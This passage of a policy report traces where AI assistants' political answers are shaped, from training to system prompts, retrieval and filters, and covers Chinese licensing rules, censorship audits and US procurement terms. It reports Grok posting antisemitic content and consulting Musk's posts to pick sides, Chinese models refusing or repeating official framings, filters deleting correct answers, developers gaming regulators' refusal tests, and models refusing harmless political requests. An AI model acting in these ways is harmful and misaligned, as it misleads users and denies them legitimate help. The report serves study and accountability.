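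OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's Model Spec, lists two rules: the assistant should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models, compares Claude's position with that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. Under the constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions on divisive ones, but where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly even if the conclusion is unwelcome.

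Both companies therefore have to decide which questions are contested. This gives a government a way to change an answer without challenging the commitment to balance, by arguing that a question the developer treats as settled is open, or that one it treats as open is settled. A ministry that wants its account of a massacre included as one of several perspectives needs only to argue that the question is open.

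Less in the documents applies directly to requests from governments. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Inserting a slanted instruction at an official's request would break that promise, but the promise does not mention training data or the choice of search results. OpenAI also lists maintaining its "license to operate" as one of the specification's three goals, and its hard rules require models to avoid breaking the law, so a change in the law could justify a change in the rules. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. That instruction applies more clearly to a government using Claude to persecute its opponents than to an official who calls the company to complain about an answer.

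Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Contributors include legal and global affairs staff, who presumably deal with governments. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's constitution does not specify who must approve amendments. Anthropic can also give Claude supplementary guidelines on particular issues, but it states in *Claude's new constitution* that these should never conflict with the main document.

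OpenAI publishes successive versions of its specification on the code-sharing site GitHub, so anyone can compare their wording. But the company does not announce every update in a blog post, and the specification leaves out some internal policy distinctions. A published edit is good evidence of what a developer intended, but weaker evidence of what its model will do.

### The system prompt

The model processes the system prompt together with the user's question, so a new system prompt can affect the next conversation without retraining. Twice in 2025, a few lines in Grok's system prompt substantially changed its answers.

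At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the name of HBO's streaming service. xAI said an unauthorised change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar incident in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without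 review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The July incident began over the 4 July weekend, when xAI told Grok in a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Late on 7 July, a separate software update restored some old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI suspended its replies that evening.

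xAI later apologised and gave an unusually specific account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Its engineers experimented with removing instructions and traced the behaviour to three of the old ones. Grok was not to fear offending politically correct people, it was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and it was to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Together, the company concluded, these led Grok to echo extremist views already present in a thread. Nothing in the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer who checked them only for political content might have approved them. The update was live for 16 hours.

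xAI removed the old instructions and published a new prompt. The programmer Simon Willison noticed, however, that the line about offending politically correct people did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating the public collection by hand, so what it published could differ from what Grok was running on. Publication had let outsiders see one change that month and miss another that xAI itself considered more important.

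To test how much such prompts matter, the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the one from early July, it named the left. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, without these prompts, gave more neutral answers.

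This is unusually good evidence that the prompt changed the answers, because the reporters could vary the prompt and ask the same questions again. The control was imprecise, since many answers moved away from the views that Musk had publicly favoured. The reporters could test only the prompts they had, so their reconstruction would omit any unpublished lines. The evidence doesn't show that a government was involved, but a developer willing to change an answer overnight for its owner has the technical means to do the same for an official.

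In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published system prompts for their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's promise about its system messages against an official copy. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own website and apps, not to businesses that reach Claude through its programming interface and write their own prompts.

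### Retrieval

When an assistant searches the web, the model writes a query, search software returns documents, and the model writes its answer with their text as part of its input. The query, the ranking of results and which sites allow access can all change the answer. If the search returns five pages from one side of a dispute, even a model with no particular leaning may give that side's account.

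Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how an assistant's answers can come to follow its owner's views without an instruction. When a user asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison and others reproduced the behaviour. The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, and in fact called for sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Willison's explanation was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own answers. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of "you", produced a longer answer with arguments for both sides.

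xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. It also said that a fix to the underlying model was in preparation, which suggests that it did not regard the prompt as a complete remedy.

A developer can change its search provider or exclude a website within hours. Website owners can admit or block an assistant's search software, and anyone can publish a page for it to find. Users can also inspect more of retrieval than of training, because many assistants link to their sources and Grok displayed its search queries. But the links do not show which pages the software ranked too low or could not open.

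### The output filter

An output filter checks the user's question, the model's answer or both. It may be a list of forbidden words or a second model trained to recognise forbidden subjects. When the filter finds a match, the software can block the text, replace it or have the model generate another answer. Blocking only removes answers, but generating new ones until one passes can slant what the user reads towards what the filter allows.

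OpenAI says its specification covers only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. After the July incident, Grok's account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline*. The announcement included no definition of hate speech and no indication of whether xAI used a separate filter. Political filtering is clearer in Chinese assistants, and the rules for licensing them help to explain it.

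The developer, or another company that hosts the model, can add a forbidden term to a filter in minutes, although training a new classifier takes longer. Users may notice repeated refusals in identical words or see an answer vanish after it begins to appear, but they cannot see the rule behind it. If the model can be downloaded, a researcher can run it without the filter and compare the answers.

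### One answer, six possible origins

Suppose a user asks, "Is Taiwan part of China?" and an assistant answers yes and adds that most countries accept this. The reply omits that Taiwan has its own elected government and that some countries acknowledge Beijing's claim without endorsing it. The assistant could have arrived at this answer in any of six ways.

The model may have learned from text in which the claim appeared more often than the objections to it. If its pretraining was more balanced, raters may have rewarded this answer for being short and confident. The developer's behaviour specification may treat sovereignty as a settled legal matter, so that training discouraged listing competing views. The system prompt may tell the assistant to follow official diplomatic positions. The assistant may have searched the web and found the Chinese foreign ministry's page, while Taiwanese or Japanese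 government sites blocked its access. Or a filter may have rejected a fuller first answer for calling Taiwan a country, and the model then wrote this one.

An investigator could narrow down where a default answer is set by switching off web search, then asking the question through the programming interface without the company's system prompt. If the model is downloadable, running it elsewhere would remove the company's filter. Separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training is harder because most commercial developers do not release the model as it was before post-training. An answer may also have several causes, so removing one might not change it.

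Finding where a default answer was set would not reveal why it was set. A rater who prefers short answers and a manager who wants to please Beijing could both lead to the same reward for the same answer. The table below shows roughly how long a change takes at each place and what outsiders can normally see.

| Place | Speed of change | Who controls it | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
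| Pretraining data | Months for a new model, less for continued training | The developer selects the text; anyone can publish more of it | Very low unless the developer releases the data |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | The developer, partly through the raters it hires | Low: answers change between versions, but the examples and ratings usually stay private |
| Behaviour specification | Immediate for the text, up to months for the model | The developer | High if the developer publishes every version, though the model may not follow it |
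| System prompt | Minutes to hours | The developer, or a business that builds on its model | High if the published copy is complete, otherwise low |
| Retrieval | Minutes to days | The developer, the search provider and website owners | Partial: users may see the cited pages but not the missing ones |
| Output filter | Minutes for a word list, longer for a classifier | The developer or the company that hosts the model | Partial: users may see a refusal but not the rule behind it |

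## What do governments require before an assistant may be offered to the public?

China's rules for AI assistants cover most of the stages at which a developer can set a default answer, from the web pages in the training data to the filter on the finished reply. Chinese regulators cannot read an assistant's answers in advance, so before launch companies must sample their data, test their models with questions and report the results. Other governments have only occasionally used their power to allow or block an assistant, usually after it had already caused offence.

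### From a political duty to registration

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The prohibition on harming the nation's image can cover true statements.

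Article 17 makes this duty a condition of entering the market. It covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes any general assistant open to the public. Providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before release. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that the government leaves daily censorship to companies and monitors them, with the power to fine them or shut them down.

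The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an audit by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, puts the total at 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025. Most of the apps call a model that another company has already filed. These figures include only successful applicants, so they do not show how many companies failed or what officials asked applicants to change.

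Supervision continues after registration. Between April and July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". In its report on the results in Beijing, which Pan and Xu quote, the CAC said that the developer BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and that two other companies had begun blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. The CAC has reason to advertise its successes, but this is rare direct testimony that official pressure led named companies to change their training data and filters.

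### The examination

The Measures do not explain how to test a model for socialist values. TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity, supplied a method in February 2024, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The drafters of the method included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several companies whose own models would have to pass the test, among them Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company, BaiChuan and Zhipu.

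The document lists 31 risks. The first eight concern core socialist values and largely repeat Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover matters such as copyright, trade secrets, defamation, privacy and unreliable answers. Many of these would be ordinary in European or American rules. The same procedures apply to all 31, so a company uses the same tools to screen for separatism and personal insults.

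Before collecting text from a source, a company must sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", then check again after collection. It may not train on information that the state blocks under its cybersecurity laws, and it must balance foreign text with domestic text. Next it filters the whole collection and takes the samples shown in the table below. The people who label training examples need written rules for all 31 risks, and a second person must approve every safety label.

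The company keeps a library of forbidden keywords for its filters. The recommended library has at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks, and is updated weekly. The company also writes three banks of test questions. The first has about 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and test the content of answers. The second has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 it should answer.

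| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers, checked in three separate ways | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
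| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report. The pass marks are mandatory, but the sizes of the keyword library and the 2,000-question bank are only recommended, and falling short of them does not affect the overall result.

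The document defines "model-generated content" as the model's output before any further processing. If assessors follow that definition, a company has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers, because it cannot reach the 90% mark by attaching an output filter to an unrestricted model. The version anyone later downloads has had that training too.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, now covers the same subjects. Two state standards bodies issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compared a draft with the 2024 document and found that it kept most of the content and mainly changed the section on the model itself. The final version adds much more detail on topics such as personal information and copyright.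 CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

The new standard is also recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" in its name indicates. The Chinese text, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), places the list of risks and the assessment methods in annexes labelled as informative. In 2024 the list was binding and the methods were part of the main text. The change formally loosens the rules, but a company still needs the CAC to accept its filing, and CEIAS, writing eight months after the standard took effect, still describes the 90% and 5% limits as conditions of approval.

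### Why silence is not enough

The 5% limit on refusals is meant to stop companies from avoiding trouble by training their models to refuse every political question. The bank of questions a model should answer must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs".

Suppose the bank includes a question about how China chooses its leaders. A refusal counts towards the 5% limit on refusals. A reply that voters cannot remove the ruling party might count as harming the image of the state, and so fail on content. The safest answer uses terms that officials already use. Together, the two limits give developers a reason to train models to give the official account, although the rules do not prescribe the wording.

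Companies can make the limit easier to meet because they write the questions. Each subject needs at least 20 questions, which is 4% of a 500-question bank. A model that refused every question on one subject could therefore pass if the company had written only 20 on it. If the questions were spread evenly over all 13 subjects, the same model would refuse nearly 8% and fail. A company can also fill the history section with questions about ancient dynasties. As CEIAS points out, a model can stay under the limit and still refuse many harmless questions that touch on sensitive matters. The CAC's own audits may catch some of this. According to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu, specialised teams checked how often models responded appropriately to politically sensitive queries.

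DeepSeek's models have moved in the direction the rules encourage. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, reported that R1-0528, released in May 2025, consistently gave template answers that followed the government's framing when asked about sensitive Chinese subjects. Data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showed that it was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model up to that point. DeepSeek has not explained the change, so it is unknown whether the refusal limit caused it.

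### What Chinese models refused

Pan and Xu's study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, is the most careful comparison of Chinese and foreign models on politics. The two political scientists wrote 145 questions in Chinese in June 2023, before the Measures took effect. The subjects came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Each question was a plain request for information, for example about the journalist Gao Yu or the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Thirty were less sensitive, such as those on Xi Jinping, the charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Baidu, China's censored search engine, returned information on all thirty.

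The researchers tested nine models, seven from 2023 and two from 2025. They aimed for 100 separate conversations with each model, asking the questions in random order, but could not get that many from Baidu's Ernie Bot. They identified refusals by typical phrases, such as "sorry" and "I cannot", combined with a limit on length. They called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. The table gives results for questions in Chinese, which Pan and Xu break down by model in their supplement. Ranges cover runs with different randomness settings.

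| Model | Developed in | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36.5% | 21.5–22.6% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 31.7–32.0% | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | China | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2.8% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | United States | 1.6–2.4% | 10.0–10.7% |
| Llama 2 | United States | 1.3% | Not measured |
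| GPT-4o | United States | 0–0.1% | 7.8–8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0% | 6.2–7.1% |

The models divide cleanly by country in refusal rates but not in accuracy. BaiChuan and ChatGLM made slightly fewer complete errors than GPT-4, so only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot stand out for their errors. The method for judging accuracy also matched human readers' judgments only 83% of the time. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even after the researchers removed refusals, but much of that gap comes from GPT-4o's unusually long answers. DeepSeek's remaining answers were about as long as GPT-4's.

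The inaccurate answers took three forms. One Chinese model disputed the premise of a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replying that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Another answered a question about internet censorship by omitting the Great Firewall and stating that the government manages the internet according to law. A third invented a biography for Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, calling him a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The first two answers resemble official language. The third may have been an ordinary error by a model trained on too little text about Liu, although censorship could be the reason there was so little.

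Chinese censors have spent decades removing text that a model might otherwise have learned from, so the pattern might come from the training data without any deliberate restriction of the model. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the models the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the whole explanation, a Chinese model should refuse far less in English, where it can draw on uncensored text. The models did refuse somewhat less, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The test is imperfect because a model can carry what it learned in one language into another. But a gap in the training text is more likely to produce a wrong answer than a polite refusal, so the polite refusals suggest that the pattern comes from post-training.

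The gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models was considerably smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions. This is evidence against two other explanations for the gap, that Chinese models are technically weaker or that their customers have different tastes, because either should make them refuse ordinary questions too. The refusals were concentrated on questions about democratic movements, ethnic conflict and protest, with few on leaders and policies.

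The evidence on timing is weaker. ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and its version was the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and one early model is not enough to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish cause. Its results make deliberate restriction the best explanation for most of the gap, but they do not show which rule or official a company had in mind.

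The researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they could also have missed restrictions in the apps that most people use. In manual tests, they saw services delete whole conversations. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### Filters around the model

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined censorship in the finished products in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to the chat websites of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, asking each question five times in English, in simplified Chinese and in traditional Chinese. They recorded the data passing between each website and their browser, which showed at what point a service stopped a reply.

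All five services blocked some questions on arrival and some answers during or after generation. Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi also stopped some replies after a web search returned results. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These counts exclude refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao's low figure does not mean it answered freely.

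Apart from Baidu, which rarely blocked questions on arrival, the services blocked the same questions at that stage in all five runs, including one about Tiananmen Square in 1989. Blocking of answers was much less consistent. Of the 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked in every run, presumably because a model words its answer differently each time and does not always use the term that triggers the filter. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen wrote a complete and correct answer naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

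A question about the country's leadership seems to be one a model should answer, and the model did answer it. The 2024 document limits refusals "of the model", so a company might pass the test with a model that answers such questions and then run a filter that blocks the answers. Companies have good reason to keep such filters. Training makes an unwanted answer less likely but cannot rule it out, and a company may worry more about one embarrassing screenshot than about a hundred needless refusals.

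### Do the restrictions travel?

The Chinese rules protect the public in mainland China, and the 2024 document does not cover services offered only outside it, including in Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. Users elsewhere can still encounter the restrictions. Ablove and colleagues found the same kinds of blocking when they repeated their tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Changing language made little difference on DeepSeek's website, which blocked 28 of 80 questions in English and 30 in each form of Chinese.

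Many foreign businesses instead download a Chinese model and run it on their own computers, without the Chinese company's filters. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, tested DeepSeek's models this way in September 2025 and measured how often their answers agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points. DeepSeek V3.1's answers did so in 12% of cases in Chinese and 5% in English, against 2 to 3% for American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Because the test excluded the company's filters, the tendency must lie in the model itself.

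CAISI summarised the result as four times as many such narratives as the American models repeated, which sounds more alarming than 5% of English answers. That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions and found a sharper contrast between languages. In Chinese, its answers agreed with the talking points about as often as those of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but they hardly ever did in Spanish or Arabic.

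CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American technology. The president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A few months earlier, a State Department official had said the government might publish such tests to raise awareness of ideological bias, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do.

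A government with a stake in the answer chose the talking points and the publication date. That does not make the measurements wrong, and independent researchers have found the same general pattern. CAISI has also published no comparable figures for newer models. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capabilities, and its July *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities and security, but neither reports on political narratives.

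The more recent CEIAS audit put 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models in April 2026, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of minorities. It looked for answers that replaced discussion of the country with praise of China or official Chinese positions. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. Whether this happened depended more on the topic of the question than on the country's relations with Beijing.

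On the ten most sensitive topics, such material displaced a substantial part of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. The rate rose from 41% in English to 83% in Mandarin for Kimi, from 35% to 75% for DeepSeek V3.2, and from 8% to 62% for GLM-5, but stayed at about 14% for Qwen 3.5. Qwen was no freer on Taiwan, however. It failed on all but one of the 40 questions, and began its answer to one about food by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

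These percentages are less certain than they look. In the audit, each model received each question once per language, and Claude scored the answers. The questions went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The results therefore show what an OpenRouter customer might have received, but not how much of it came from the models themselves.

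*Controlling information in the age of AI*, however, which tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, reports that answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Testers may disagree partly because they reached the models in different ways. A chat service can apply the same filter and instructions in every language, whereas a downloaded model's restrictions come only from its training, which may be stricter in Chinese because its developers and their regulator test mostly in Chinese.

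Businesses also build new models from Chinese ones. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who did so struggled to remove the official guidance. But CTGT, an American AI company, found that censorship did not carry over to a new model it trained on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in them. Both findings can be right, because a developer that adapts a Chinese model starts with all its parameters, while CTGT's model learned only from the text it was shown. CTGT tested only one pair of models and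 could not explain the result.

### Permission to operate elsewhere

India briefly tried to require government permission for some AI models. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. In an advisory on 1 March, the information technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them not to let their models threaten the integrity of elections.

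Start-ups and investors protested, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to demand permission. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory, in which it dropped the permission requirement but still demanded labels on unreliable output. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India that month. It was introducing the same restriction in other countries, so the advisory may not have been the cause.

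On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so the court was applying an existing law to a chatbot's posts. Grok itself remained available. xAI had already suspended Grok's replies on X over that week's antisemitic posts, so any later change in Grok's answers cannot be attributed to the court.

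Italy used the same power to protect personal data in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. The order did not concern political answers, but it showed that one national regulator could make a leading developer change its product within a month. Of these cases, only China's registration system makes political content a standing condition of launch.

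A country's speech laws may also affect assistants whose developers never sought its permission. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had testers in Australia ask ten models from American and Chinese companies for political criticism of ten governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer ones, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against the Saudi crown prince but fulfilled all five for one against President Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

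The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders when they refused requests, then criticised leaders of freer countries without mentioning it. Gemini 3 Pro told a user in Australia that it could not criticise the King of Thailand or violate laws against insulting the monarchy, although Thai law did not apply to the user. These refusals do not show that any government asked for them. The models may have picked up the pattern from text about the laws of less free countries, or from safety training that taught them to avoid anything illegal.

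## What does the US government demand of the models it buys?

President Trump's July 2025 order binds federal agencies, not developers, so its effect on AI models depends on the contract terms officials based on it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, published two drafts of a standard clause before the final version took effect on 19 October 2026. The final clause leaves out most of the order's language about ideology but gives officials a broad right to test a model and stop using it.

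### The order and its exception

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, 2025) directs agency heads to buy only LLMs built according to two Unbiased AI Principles. One of these, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

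The order's requirement of ideological neutrality means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or they are otherwise "readily accessible" to the user.

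An official who asks for a speech in favour of tariffs has prompted the one-sidedness, so the model may write the speech. The ban on encoding judgments therefore mainly governs default answers. The meaning of "readily accessible" is less clear. Under the order, the budget office must let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, so a developer could apparently keep an ideological judgment if it did so openly.

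Suppose a system prompt told the assistant to use whatever pronouns a person prefers. An official could object because the order lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. A developer that had published the prompt could invoke the order's exception for judgments that users are able to read. The official could reply that this exception applies only to the ban on encoding judgments, and that the requirement not to favour DEI has no exception.

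The ban also covers only what developers do intentionally, but slant often arises unintentionally. Researchers trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, and the models still scored left-leaning political statements higher. A developer whose model had that kind of slant would not have broken the ban, even though the model would not be neutral.

### What vendors have to hand over

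The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 120 days to write guidance for agencies. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. The memo restates both principles and the exception almost word for word, but leaves out "such as DEI".

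Under the memo, agencies must require compliance with the principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM. They must also ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a model card, system card or data card (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers commonly publish the first two already, so meeting this minimum takes them little extra work.

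An agency that wants more can ask what the developer did in training to affect factual accuracy, what the system prompt says about disputed information, which outputs the filters restrict, and how the model performed on bias tests, such as matched pairs of prompts on political topics. Vought suggested that models serving the public may warrant these extra requests. They would cover nearly every part of an assistant where a developer can set a default answer, including the system prompts that most leading developers keep private. But the vendor gives the documents to the agency, and it is not clear that the clerk who uses the assistant can see them, let alone a citizen who receives a letter drafted with it.

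One item on the longer list covers changes made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". A vendor would have to report altering a model to comply with EU or Chinese rules or, on a literal reading, California's. The list has no equivalent item for changes made to satisfy the federal government.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo sets no minimum level of detail and lets vendors evaluate themselves. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, for example, did not contain the word "bias". Hickok also objects that reports of bad outputs usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. The memo partly addresses this by also requiring agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations.

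National security systems are exempt. The legal definition includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, but not routine business systems such as payroll. The order called only for exceptions "as appropriate", but Vought exempted the whole category and encouraged agencies to apply the rules to it where practicable.

If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the order allows the agency to end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. To support termination, the memo advises agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, but the order has no end date.

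### Three versions of one clause

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles. The draft again named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma, three months after OMB had dropped it. It also left out the exception for prompted or accessible judgments, so a cautious vendor might have wondered whether its model could still write the speech about tariffs.

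The same draft would bar a system from refusing a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts, a law firm, pointed out that this could conflict with the duty to be truthful, because developers train models to refuse some questions the models cannot answer reliably. GSA released the draft the same week the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a similar demand for unrestricted use.

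GSA's second draft, published on 17 June, dropped the ban on refusals and the reference to DEI, but was stricter about the principles themselves. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the contractor now had to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts towards it. The draft also listed ways a contractor might embed ideological judgments, all of which can shape a model's default answers: the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval, system prompts and other configuration.

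GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles. It instead requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains.

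Officials kept the right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and any other factor they choose. They can also suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft let them suspend it only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Text | Accuracy | Ideology | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
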